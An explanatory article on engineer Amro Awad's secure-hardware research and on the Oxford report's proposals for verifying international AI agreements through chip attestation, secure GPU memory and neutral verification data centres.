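# Amro Awad and hardware-based verification of international AI agreements

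## Amro Awad's career and what he has said about AI

Amro Awad, an engineer at the University of Oxford who designs secure computer hardware, co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) with 26 others. The report examines how states could check agreements about artificial intelligence (AI), and its most ambitious proposals depend on computer hardware. A government may be willing to limit its AI work only if its rivals accept the same limits, and it has little reason to take their word for it. If nobody can detect cheating, a promise to hold back disadvantages only the party that keeps it. Arms control faced the same problem, and according to the report, new ways of checking missiles towards the end of the Cold War helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

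*Verification* is any process that parties to an agreement use to check whether the others are complying. The *Prover* is the state showing that it complies, and the *Verifier* is the state, or sometimes an international body, that checks. Under many agreements, each state would be both at once. *Compute* means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the processing those chips supply.

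Compute matters because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to check. Anyone with access to a data set or an algorithm can copy it in moments, but a chip has a physical location, draws power and can be counted by an inspector. Harack and colleagues argue that accounting for all the most advanced AI chips is comparatively easy, while accounting for every person who might know a secret is extremely hard. They admit an exception, since the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as the specialised chips.

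Counting chips or photographing their building by satellite does not reveal what the chips compute. To learn that, researchers look to *hardware-enabled mechanisms*, physical devices or chip features that report on or limit how computing hardware is used. Some would sit on the AI chip and others elsewhere, for instance in network equipment. The field aims to build hardware that enforces rules on its own use and withstands tampering by an adversary, according to *Aidan O'Gara*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of one of its doctoral researchers. In a treaty, the most likely adversary is the chips' owner, the Prover, which keeps them in its own buildings and has the money and patience of a state.

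### Career

Awad's background is in computer architecture, the design of processors and memory. He earned his first degree at the Jordan University of Science and Technology in 2011 and his doctorate in computer engineering at North Carolina State University in 2016, according to NC State University's *Amro Awad*. As a doctoral student he did research at HP Labs and Los Alamos National Laboratory. He then joined the technical staff of Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, and he has also worked at AMD Research, the chip company MediaTek and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

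He began teaching in 2017 as an assistant professor at the University of Central Florida and returned to North Carolina State in autumn 2020. There he led the Secure and Advanced Computer Architecture (SACA) research group, whose interests include encrypting a computer's memory and checking efficiently that nobody has altered it, according to the group's *Group Members* page. American defence bodies, including DARPA and the Naval Surface Warfare Center, funded part of his work. By April 2024 he held nine US patents, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Amro Awad* page.

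Awad is an associate professor of electrical engineering at Oxford and a tutorial fellow of University College, where he teaches undergraduates engineering and mathematics. On University College, Oxford's *Amro Awad*, he says the threats he works against include "compromised semiconductor supply chain and physical access to computing systems". People interested in treaties would want his expertise because a Verifier also worries that someone altered the chip before it arrived, or that the Prover, who has the machine, will open it up. Awad does not draw this connection on that page, and most of his work concerns commercial computing.

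In an older interview, UCF's *Computer Engineering Researcher Focuses on Designing Secure Architectures*, Awad discussed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in virtually all microprocessors that let malicious programs steal passwords and other private data. He said customers could either install expensive patches that slowed their machines or leave the machines insecure, and he wanted engineers to build in security "at design time" instead. Awad was talking about ordinary cyber-attacks and said nothing about AI governance in the interview, but the same principle applied to treaties would favour building verification features into AI chips from the start. Harack and colleagues are wary of adding new features to the chips, partly because the new chips would take several years to make up much of the world's stock.

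One of his Oxford projects is funded through Scaling Compute, a programme that aims to cut the hardware cost of training large AI models more than a thousandfold. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, awarded nearly £50 million to 12 projects under the programme in October 2024. The University of Oxford's *Large ARIA grant will help Oxford engineers revolutionise the architecture of AI* lists Awad among six leading members of a 16-person team under Noa Zilberman, a professor of engineering.

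The team is trying to improve communication between chips. Developers train a large model on many accelerators (chips specialised for heavy calculation) at once, and these have to keep exchanging data, which takes up a significant part of the processing time. The team wants to connect the accelerators with light travelling through glass, so that hundreds or even thousands fit inside a single computer. The University of Oxford's announcement, *New, ARIA-backed project aims to unlock radically cheaper AI hardware*, describes the aim as a single computer card holding everything needed to train a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its day). Martin Booth, who leads the work on optics, said that even small companies and university researchers could then afford such training. The announcement quotes Zilberman and Booth but not Awad, and it does not describe his part in the work.

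The project has no governance purpose, and its success could make governance harder. Harack and colleagues argue that large AI projects are easier to verify than small ones because they leave a large footprint in money, energy and physical space, and that smaller hardware is easier to hide. A card that could train a frontier model would greatly shrink that footprint.

### The Hardware AI Governance Lab

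Awad co-directs the Hardware AI Governance Lab with Robert Trager of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Trager also directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which hosts the lab. In May 2026 the Initiative described the lab as newly established and said its main task was to turn general ideas about governing AI into hardware designs, then build early prototypes to see whether the designs are feasible. The lab's researchers want to find new methods for verifying how AI systems behave and to learn whether hardware can enforce some rules directly.

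They also plan to study agreements between states that barely trust each other. The lab's condition is that oversight must not interrupt AI systems already in service. A state is unlikely to accept a device in its data centres if a fault or a rival's decision could shut down services its hospitals or banks depend on.

The lab lists sixteen members. Ben Harack, the 2025 report's lead author, is co-founder and research lead. Aydin Aysu, a faculty affiliate, once shared a US Navy research grant with Awad at North Carolina State for work on secure virtualization, which lets several users safely share a hardware accelerator. Other members, including James Petrie and Lisa Thiergart, had already written on verification or on hardware that enforces rules. The lab therefore brings together Awad's engineering contacts and a group that was working on treaties before the lab existed.

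The lab promised its first "hardware governance design profile" for late 2026 and described it only as a foundation for further research, development and collaboration. By 5 December 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, it had not appeared on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Publications* list, and web searches did not find it elsewhere. The Initiative published two papers on closely related hardware questions in April 2026, one on recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips and one on verifiable chip manufacturing, but neither is titled a design profile.

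### The July 2026 briefing in Parliament

Awad's clearest public statement about AI policy dates from July 2026 and concerns British dependence on foreign technology. He and Trager led an Oxford team at Evidence Week, where the charity Sense about Science brings researchers to meet members of the UK Parliament. The setting was informal, and nobody was giving formal evidence to a committee. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes small-group conversations in a room off Westminster Hall, with six briefings running at once, and says the team soon abandoned its prepared script of under five minutes.

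The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to* (2026) paraphrases Awad as arguing that who controls computing hardware matters more than where it is located. In a direct quotation, Awad said that the team had found substantial computing infrastructure on British soil, but that foreign cloud providers overwhelmingly owned it and operated it "through what is called a control plane". If those companies or their governments restricted access, he said, "the physical servers in UK data centres could become unusable".

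A control plane is the software that manages a cloud service. When a customer asks to run a job, it checks their identity and permissions, picks a machine and starts the job. The provider can run this software from another country. If the provider withdraws a customer's permission, the customer cannot start a job on a server in a British data centre, even though the server still has power and working chips. Taking over the building would not quickly restore access, because the new occupier would have to replace the management software and might find the stored data encrypted under keys held abroad.

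The team estimates that the UK hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only around 0.1%, or about one-fortieth of the capacity on its territory. The smaller figure could change considerably under a stricter or looser definition of sovereign control, and the Oxford Martin School explained neither its definition nor its method of counting. Awad's qualitative point holds as long as foreign firms run most of the capacity.

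The team also recommended that the UK establish sovereign control over the computing infrastructure needed for critical national functions. It proposed that the UK join other technologically advanced middle powers, such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium to develop the next generation of advanced AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. The school attributed both proposals to "the researchers" and did not quote Awad on either.

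The briefing was timely because US export controls had recently forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models for a time. On 7 July, the day after the briefing, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited US restrictions of this kind in a report, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) adds that the committee urged ministers to draw up an overarching plan for technological sovereignty. The Oxford Martin School said the committee's conclusions closely echoed the work of the school's researchers, though the briefing can hardly have influenced a report published only a day later.

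Awad was talking about who can switch a machine off. He was not discussing verification, in which a treaty inspector checks what a machine has been computing. The two issues overlap in the lab's condition about keeping AI systems in service, because a mechanism that let a foreign Verifier disable chips would give it the sort of power over British servers that Awad warned MPs about.

### His share in the 2025 report

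The main document on verification that bears Awad's name is the July 2025 report. It concludes that states could verify many AI agreements, and that with serious effort they could check rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. These conclusions can't be assumed to be Awad's own opinion. According to a note on the first page, each author contributed ideas or writing, but authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. The names are listed in approximately descending order of contribution, with Awad's last.

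In Awad's field, the last author is often the senior researcher who supervised the project, and Awad is the last author on seven of the ten papers that University College, Oxford lists for him. The note rules out that reading of his last place on this report. The report does not list each author's contribution, so he may have written a few paragraphs on secure hardware or advised on someone else's draft.

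His later role is stronger evidence of his views. In March 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative listed him as a research affiliate, and he has since become a faculty affiliate and co-director of a lab devoted to hardware for governance. People seldom take such a post if they think the programme is hopeless. But the role is weak evidence of his views on particulars, such as whether existing chips could withstand a determined state, or whether the checking hardware should be on the AI chip or outside it.

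Web and news searches in December 2026 found no talk, interview or post on AI governance in Awad's name alone. His colleague Harack has argued for verification under his own name in *AI Verification* (2026), an article for the legal and security publication *Lawfare*. Harack writes that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. Awad may well agree, but he has been quoted on AI policy in only three sentences, all about British servers.

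## Awad's research on protecting data inside chips

Awad has published far more about computer memory than about policy. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile lists a long series of papers on memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and a shorter series on the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. He and his co-authors intended the GPU research to protect cloud customers and devices, not to verify treaties.

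A cloud customer and a treaty Verifier both rely on a machine that somebody else owns. The customer chooses the code and wants to hide its own data, whereas the Verifier has to check code that the Prover chose, running on data that the Prover wants to hide.

### How a chip reports on itself

A company that rents a server normally has to trust the server's owner, whose staff and software can read whatever is on it. A *trusted execution environment* reduces the need for that trust by providing a protected area of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter by ordinary means. *Confidential computing* means computing on private data inside such an environment and proving it by *remote attestation*, in which the chip sends a distant party a signed statement of which hardware and software are running.

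NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, describes attestation for its H100 chip in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*. The process has five steps:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private signing key into fuses on the chip. Each chip has its own key. NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and uses it to issue a certificate for that chip.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software it is loading. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone changes the software, and engineers call it a *measurement*.
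3. The chip puts its measurements into a report and signs the report with its private key.
4. The distant party checks the signature against the chip's certificate, and the certificate against NVIDIA's own. It also asks NVIDIA whether the certificate is still valid.
5. The distant party compares the measurements with those of software it already knows and accepts. If they match, it sends over its secrets, such as the key that decrypts an AI model.

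The GPU's report covers only the GPU. An H100 in confidential mode works with a protected virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor, and that processor separately measures the software it has loaded. The distant party needs those measurements as well as the GPU's report.

Attestation is typically a one-time event at startup, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which describes the newer Blackwell chips. The attestation report therefore establishes which software started, but not what that software did over the following weeks. Five conditions would have to hold before a Verifier could treat the report as evidence of what a chip computed. The list is this author's reconstruction, not Awad's or a published standard.

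1. The code that the chip measured is the code that ran.
2. Nobody altered the data in memory afterwards.
3. Nobody has extracted the signing key. Anyone who had it could sign false reports on any computer.
4. Both parties trust the chip's maker, which installs the keys and issues the certificates.
5. The Prover has left out no relevant chips. A truthful report from one chip reveals nothing about another in a hidden building.

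Awad's memory research mainly helps to show that data was not altered. It also helps to show that the right code ran, because an attacker who can rewrite memory can change a program after the chip has measured it. It does little to address stolen keys, distrust of the chip's maker or hidden chips.

### Secure memory

A processor holds only a small amount of data on its chip and keeps the rest in separate memory. Someone with physical access can attach a probe to the wires between the two, then read or change what passes along them. In *secure memory*, the processor encrypts the contents and checks them for tampering, including the replacement of new data with old.

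The usual method of encryption is *counter mode*. The processor keeps a counter for each block of memory and raises it every time it writes to the block. It feeds the block's address and counter into a standard cipher, AES, with a secret key $K$, which yields a random-looking string called a pad, $P$. It then combines the pad with the data $D$ to get the encrypted data $C$:

$$P = \mathrm{AES}_K(\text{address}, \text{counter}), \qquad C = D \oplus P, \qquad D = C \oplus P$$

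The symbol $\oplus$ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Doing this twice with the same pad restores the original, so the same operation encrypts and decrypts. The method is fast because the processor can compute the pad while it waits for the data to arrive. The counter must never repeat for the same address, because two pieces of data would then share a pad. An attacker could apply $\oplus$ to the two encrypted versions, which would cancel the pad and leave $D_1 \oplus D_2$.

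Encryption does not prevent tampering. In counter mode, an attacker who flips one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data, even without knowing the contents. The processor therefore stores each block with a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short string computed from the encrypted data, its address and counter using another secret key. When the processor reads the block, it computes the code again, and a mismatch reveals the change.

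An attacker can still get past the MAC by replaying old data. Suppose a training program stores a running total of the calculations it has done. Early on, the total is 40 and the block's counter is 7, and the attacker copies the encrypted total, the counter and the MAC. Later the program writes a total of 900 and the counter rises to 8. The attacker then restores all three old items. The processor recomputes the MAC and gets a match, because it generated the old MAC from that same encrypted total and counter. It reads the total as 40, so the record omits most of the work.

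An *integrity tree* prevents this. The processor hashes the counters in groups, hashes those hashes in groups, and so on until one hash remains, the root, which never leaves the chip. If the tree covers only this counter and a neighbour at 3, the root after the last write is $H(8,3)$. When the attacker restores the old counter, the processor computes $H(7,3)$, which does not match the root, and raises an alarm. In a larger tree, the attacker could rewrite every level except the root. The *Bonsai Merkle tree*, the version most common in this research, stays small by covering only the counters, since the MACs tie the data to them.

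### Why protection slows a GPU

These methods come from ordinary processors, where they work acceptably. In *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs* (2021), a study that did not involve Awad, Yuan, Yudha and colleagues added them to a simulated NVIDIA Volta GPU. Its speed, measured in instructions per cycle, fell by 65.9% on average and by 91% on the worst-affected program.

The slowdown came mainly from fetching counters, MACs and tree nodes, which sit in the same memory as the data. Fetching them takes up bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second, and many GPU programs are already short of it. A short delay for decryption has little effect on speed, because a GPU runs thousands of small tasks at once and switches to another when one has to wait. The researchers confirmed this by changing one thing at a time. Making the cryptography instantaneous hardly sped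 up the GPU, but with an ideal on-chip store for the security data, it rarely had to fetch any and ran almost as fast as an unprotected GPU.

The 65.9% figure comes from a crude design with no hardware to merge repeated requests for the same security data. *Bandwidth-Efficient Secure Memory Designs for GPUs* (2023), Yuan's doctoral thesis, reports a 59.2% slowdown for an unimproved design. Awad was on the thesis's examining committee. The thesis also describes PSSM, a design by Yuan, Yan Solihin and Huiyang Zhou that keeps separate security data for each section of the GPU's memory and fetches it in smaller pieces. PSSM cut the slowdown to 16.8%. With encryption alone, the slowdown was 5.2%, so most of what remained came from guarding against tampering and replay. A Verifier would need those protections to know that data stayed unaltered.

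### Plutus

In *Plutus* (2023), Abdullah, Zhou and Awad took PSSM as their baseline and tried to reduce its extra memory traffic. They trust only the GPU chip and assume an attacker can read and rewrite anything outside it, partly because GPU makers buy memory from other firms and would like to pick the cheapest or fastest without having to trust the supplier. The paper doesn't cover attackers who infer secrets from timing, power use, electromagnetic emissions or the pattern of addresses the GPU reads.

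The most original idea in Plutus is to check data without fetching its MAC. GPU programs often reuse the same values, so Plutus keeps 256 recently seen values on the chip for each section of memory. It also uses a different form of encryption, AES-XTS, in which changing any bit of a 16-byte block scrambles the whole block. Tampered data therefore decrypts to random numbers, which almost never match the stored values. If enough of the decrypted values match, the GPU accepts the data. Otherwise, it fetches the MAC as usual.

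A short calculation shows how many matches are enough. Each 16-byte block holds four values, and Plutus counts a match when the first 28 bits of a value agree with a stored one. A random value matches one of the 256 with probability $p = 256/2^{28} = 2^{-20}$. The chance that at least three of the four match is about

$$4p^3 = 4 \times 2^{-60} = 2^{-58}$$

which is below the $2^{-56}$ that the authors accept as safe. Requiring only two matches would raise the chance to about $6p^2$, or roughly 1 in 180 billion, which is too high by their standard. Replayed data fails as well, because the integrity tree still protects the counters and old data decrypts to nonsense under a new counter.

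Plutus also makes the counters smaller. Programs write to most GPU data rarely or never, so most counters stay near zero and a full-sized counter wastes space. Plutus gives each 32-byte piece of data a 3-bit counter and uses the full-sized counter only when the small one runs out. The 3-bit counters share a small tree of their own. Plutus also lets the GPU fetch security data in pieces of 32 bytes instead of 128, which avoids loading three neighbouring pieces it does not need. This change enlarges the tree from about 145 kilobytes to 1.33 megabytes.

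Abdullah and colleagues tested the design in a simulator set up like a Volta GPU with 4 gigabytes of protected memory. They took programs from four standard collections, chose those that used more than a fifth of the available bandwidth, and ran up to the first two billion instructions of each. Plutus was 16.86% faster than PSSM on average and 58.38% faster in the best case. It cut the traffic from security data by 48.14%. The paper's conclusion gives 11.65% and 42.14% instead, without explaining the difference, but its abstract and results give the higher figures.

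Fetching smaller pieces helped most. On its own, it made the GPU 10.57% faster, compared with 4.94% for the value check and 2.07% for the small counters. These gains are relative to PSSM, itself a protected design, so they do not show how much slower Plutus is than an unprotected GPU. The paper does report power use relative to an unprotected GPU, with protection adding 36.9% under a version of PSSM with longer MACs and 17.8% under Plutus.

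### Giving some data less protection

*Adaptive Security Support for Heterogeneous Memory on GPUs* (Yuan, Awad and colleagues, 2022) saves bandwidth by giving each kind of data only the protections it needs. Data that never changes can't be replayed, because it has no older version. GPU programs usually copy in their inputs and then only read them, so the inputs need encryption and MACs but no integrity tree, and they can all share one counter on the chip. Results and intermediate data need all three protections, while data on the GPU chip itself needs none.

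Reusing memory creates a gap in this scheme. If one program finishes and another loads new inputs into the same place, an attacker could put the old inputs back. The paper's fix is to raise the shared counter before the GPU treats the region as read-only again, which makes the old data useless.

They also reduce the number of MACs by using one for every 4 kilobytes, instead of every 128 bytes, where a program reads memory in sequence. Small detectors on the chip predict which data is read-only (with 89% accuracy) and which the program reads in sequence (with 83% accuracy). A wrong prediction slows the program but doesn't weaken security.

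On 15 programs that use memory heavily, the design cut the average slowdown relative to an unprotected GPU from 53.9% to 8.09%, compared with 18.6% for PSSM. Programs that write often and access scattered memory locations still ran noticeably slower. The design should suit running a trained AI model, because the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed while it answers questions. Training would benefit less because it constantly changes the weights. The tests did not include a large language model, so both points are inferences from how the design works.

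AI chips may not need this protection. The 2022 paper deals with memory in separate chips on the circuit board, whereas the H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the maker seals into the same package as the GPU. Yuan, Awad and colleagues assume that attackers cannot reach memory soldered inside the package. *Plutus*, which Awad also co-wrote, treats only the GPU chip itself as trusted and counts memory stacks from other firms as untrusted. Assuming that the whole package is secure is reasonable if the attacker is a dishonest technician in a cloud company, but much less so if it is a state that could open the package in a laboratory.

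Yuan's thesis adds another scheme, *delta counters*. Awad's profile at Oxford's engineering department lists a paper of the same name, but the design and figures here come from the thesis. Neighbouring counters tend to have similar values, so the GPU can describe a whole group approximately. For 16 kilobytes of data, the usual method fetches 128 counters of 7 bits each, or 896 bits. A delta counter uses 12 bits to record the group's lowest, most common and highest values.

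The GPU then has to work out the exact counter for each block. It tries the most common value first and uses the MAC to check it. This uses spare computing capacity to save bandwidth, which is scarcer on a GPU. To save more bandwidth, the scheme also compresses the data and stores the MAC in the freed space. Yuan reports an average slowdown of 2.01% compared with an unprotected GPU, or 2.83% when the MACs are stored in memory chips normally reserved for error correction.

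Such low figures depend heavily on the simulation. In *Common Counters* (2021), Na and colleagues reported a slowdown of 2.9% for a rival design. When Yuan, Awad and colleagues simulated that design under their own assumptions, the slowdown was 49.4%. They blamed the way the design organised its security data, which made different sections of memory fetch the same items repeatedly. Another group could also get a very different figure for delta counters. In addition, the simulated Volta and Turing GPUs are several generations older than the chips a treaty would cover.

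### What commercial AI chips protect

According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was the only AI accelerator with a trusted execution environment in large-scale use in September 2025. An H100 in confidential mode encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, and blocks unauthorised software from reading the GPU's memory. It does not encrypt that memory or NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA explains that it considers the memory, known as HBM, "secure against everyday physical attack tools".

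Blackwell chips encrypt NVLink for groups of up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion parameters on them and found that confidential mode reduced output by between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on the load. These measurements on real hardware are better evidence than a simulation, but they cover only running a model, not training one. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of GPUs, so encryption within groups of eight would protect only a small part of the traffic.

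Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that it does, but the paper includes no test of a Blackwell chip in confidential mode because no cloud company offered one. *CloakLM* (2026) states that model weights sit unencrypted in the memory of both Hopper and Blackwell, and that encrypting them would slow every memory access too much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes data in GPU memory as protected, which could mean encryption or a block on access. NVIDIA's article on Blackwell mentions encryption for NVLink but not for memory. The *CloakLM* account is more likely to be correct because it is later and more specific, and a Verifier should not assume that the memory is encrypted until NVIDIA documents it.

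*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security study of the H100, found that NVIDIA had disclosed too little for outsiders to judge whether the chip's protections would withstand various attacks. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* declared the Blackwell version of these protections ready for general use with single B200 GPUs, although it could not yet replace its encryption keys periodically.

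Attestation has spread beyond the GPU. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes it for several network cards and for the switch chip that links GPUs together. A data centre's owner can use it to confirm that this equipment runs the expected software. A Verifier that chose to monitor the traffic between AI chips would need the same assurance about the monitoring equipment.

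## The Oxford scheme for checking AI agreements

Attestation can show which software started on a chip. A treaty would require much broader evidence, for example that none of a rival's data centres trained a forbidden model last year. In the July 2025 report that Awad co-signed, Harack and colleagues ask which AI agreements states could verify without revealing the secrets they are determined to keep. They make four pessimistic assumptions so that their proposals would still work if the technology and the politics turned out badly.

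Two of the assumptions concern technology. The first is that developers can train a large model across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, so rules have to cover small sites as well as giant ones. Google had already trained a Gemini model across several data centres. The second is that algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same chips produce far more capable models. A plan built for fast progress still works if progress is slow, whereas wrongly assuming slow progress could leave a treaty useless.

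The other two assumptions are that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty may have to impose detailed rules on that work. These two shape the scheme most because they rule out any check that requires the Prover to open its files.

### Which agreements states could verify

The authors sort possible agreements into five families. Regulation takes up two rows below because its verdicts differ so much.

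| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting dangerous computations and responding to them | No | Maybe |
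| Regulate | Rules on data centre computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A state that receives chips can hardly prove that it will never resell them or use them for military purposes, so transfers are politically feasible only if the sender can tolerate that risk. Pooling is easier because members of a joint institution can normally see where the resources go.

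Emergency measures get only a "maybe" because they could be dangerous themselves. If a mechanism can halt a rogue AI system, an adversary might use it to halt a useful one during a war. Giving several states a veto would reduce that danger, but then they might almost never agree to use the mechanism.

The authors think a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about one year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. These figures are informed guesses based on existing literature and informal discussions between specialists, because nobody had built such a system.

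### Why weapons are harder than data centres

Evidence that a state is complying with an agreement can also help its enemies. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the security services protecting his regime. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It gets worse the more a check reveals beyond compliance, and a check that revealed nothing else might avoid it.

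Data centres come fairly close to that ideal. An inspector who walks through one sees the racks, cables and building layout that need checking. The secrets are in the data, which cryptography can protect. The number of chips is finite, so the more of their working time the Prover accounts for, the less remains for forbidden work. Satellites and spies can help find undeclared sites, but checking the computations themselves requires the Prover's cooperation.

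Nearly any design detail of a weapon such as an autonomous drone could help an enemy defeat it. Even if inspectors approved the AI model on board, the owner could load a different one the next day. A treaty could instead require that the drone's own AI have no access to the trigger, but a remote AI system could then send the order to fire. The rule would still restrict the drone somewhat, because it would have to stay in radio contact and an enemy could jam the signal.

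Rules about how armies use such weapons are even harder to check. Checking them would require battlefield records and a way to turn the laws of war into tests a computer could run. Human judges could review the records instead, but they would learn about the Prover's operations and equipment. The authors consider delaying this review until years after the fighting, but are unsure whether states would tolerate even that.

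### Private computing that leaves proof

The paper's ideal for data centres is *verifiable confidential computing*, in which nobody else can tell what the Prover computed, yet the Prover can later prove exactly and completely what it did. Completeness is difficult because existing methods can prove that a computation took place, but a treaty also needs proof that no forbidden computation took place alongside it. No existing system achieves this, and the paper proposes ways to approximate it.

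Their scheme depends on *cryptographic commitments*, short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it. To commit to a training record $x$, a machine can add a random string $r$ and compute a hash:

$$c = H(x, r)$$

The Verifier receives only $c$. When the Prover later produces $x$ and $r$, anyone who sees them can recompute the hash and compare it with $c$. Finding a different record that gives the same $c$ is practically impossible with a good hash function. The random string $r$ stops the Verifier from confirming a guess at $x$ by hashing it.

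The scheme then runs in five steps:

1. Both sides inspect the Prover's data centre and install sensors that would detect tampering. They also set up a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed.
2. The Prover does its work in private. Equipment that both sides trust generates commitments to the code, inputs and outputs, and sends them to the Verifier. The Prover keeps the data.
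3. Later, the Prover sends the data in encrypted form to a *neutral mutually verified data centre*, which the parties build and secure together. Computers there check the data against the commitments, so the Prover cannot substitute a more innocent version.
4. The computers test the data for compliance. Both sides have reviewed the testing software, but the Verifier keeps some of the test material secret.
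5. Both sides receive the results, and the facility deletes the data.

The neutral data centre would ideally be in a country allied with neither side. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers if the other tried to seize them. Hosting the data centre should give a country little power, particularly if there are several in different places.

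Construction could begin now, but there is no publicly known robust solution to the security problems. Cutting the building off from outside networks would make theft harder, but each government would still need a way to monitor the building from outside. Harack and colleagues say much of the future of AI verification depends on whether such a facility is feasible.

### Why the tests are partly secret

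If the Prover knew every question, it could train a model to pass while defeating the test's purpose. Some tests are also dangerous. For example, Harack says that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may have to contain such knowledge.

But secret tests create a risk for the Prover. A Verifier could test whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and the result might expose a battlefield weakness. The Prover could refuse any test whose code looked suspicious, and the parties could use public software to check what the secret tests measure. The authors do not claim to have solved this problem.

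Human assessors could step in when an automated result was unclear. Each would study the data inside the facility and send out a single bit, meaning "complies" or "does not comply". Because assessors' memories can't be erased, the authors consider restricting them afterwards, from a ban on certain jobs to years of living in isolation, though they think the extreme version is unworkable in most cases.

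### Two ways to produce the commitments

The first approach could be adopted quickly because it uses the confidential computing features of some AI chips already on sale. The chip attests to its software and commits to the code and data it uses. This approach requires fairly recent chips and signing keys that the Prover has not extracted. It also requires physical monitoring, because the makers did not design these features to resist a state that possesses the chip. Secure memory of the kind Awad studies would also help.

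The second approach puts new verification hardware in the network. AI chips usually work in pods, groups of dozens to hundreds that share a task. A device at the edge of each pod would commit to everything that passed in or out, and the Prover would keep a full copy. The AI chips would not need any special features. The parties would have to design the devices, agree that they were trustworthy, and prove that no other cable or transmitter carried data out of the pod.

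The devices would not observe the work directly, because recording all the traffic between chips inside a pod would be impractical. A Prover might also smuggle information out by hiding it in data that looks like noise, such as the last digits of timestamps. The authors think the necessary hardware might take only months of focused effort to develop, but they leave open its cost and performance at scale.

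Running both approaches would force a cheat to defeat two systems with different keys and hardware. Suppose that a cheat has a 20% chance of defeating one and a 5% chance of defeating the other. If the two are independent, the chance of defeating both is

$$0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.01$$

or 1%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the systems share some weak points. Both rely on the neutral data centre, which itself uses confidential computing, so a flaw there could undermine the results from either.

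### An example: a cap on training runs

Suppose two states agree that no training run may use more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training, and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is

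$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

which is about a third of the cap.

Before training, the Prover commits to the data, code, settings and starting weights it plans to use. During training, the equipment commits to regular snapshots of the weights and to a record of the work between them. The neutral data centre later receives all of this and runs several tests, including counting the operations and repeating some stretches of training to check whether the declared code and data lead from one snapshot to the next. Hardware noise can cause small differences, and Harack and colleagues are unsure whether leading AI chips can yet reproduce training exactly.

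Another test checks where the starting weights came from. Without it, a Prover could split a run of $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations into three jobs that each stayed under the cap. If the second job starts from the weights the first produced, the software adds their totals.

The Prover also has to account for the rest of its computing time, because a truthful record of one run is not enough to show compliance. If it has 10,000 chips that each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, the declared run takes about 104 days. Over a full year, the same chips could perform about $1.26 \times 10^{26}$ operations, enough to break the cap.

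If all goes well, the Verifier learns that every recorded run stayed under the cap. It also learns from the inspections roughly how many chips the Prover has, but it doesn't learn the model's size, its training data or the algorithm.

If checking happens after training, a forbidden model may already exist by the time anyone finds out. One remedy is for the equipment to encrypt the finished model with keys from both sides, so that the Prover cannot use it until the Verifier releases its key. This gives the Prover a strong reason to cooperate, but it also lets a hostile Verifier hold an expensive model hostage.

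A cruder alternative is to arrange the chips so that very large runs become perhaps a hundred times more expensive, according to calculations the authors cite. This would reveal almost nothing about the Prover's work, but it would slow down permitted projects, and the authors doubt that it could enforce a complete ban.

### How far random checks can go

Checking everything would take too much computing, especially for *inference*, the everyday use of a finished model. Under the proposed scheme, the Verifier would instead check a random sample, chosen after it has received the commitments. By then, the Prover can no longer change the records, and it could not have known beforehand which ones would be checked.

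As an illustration, suppose 1% of the recorded segments break a rule and the Verifier checks 300 at random. The chance of finding at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

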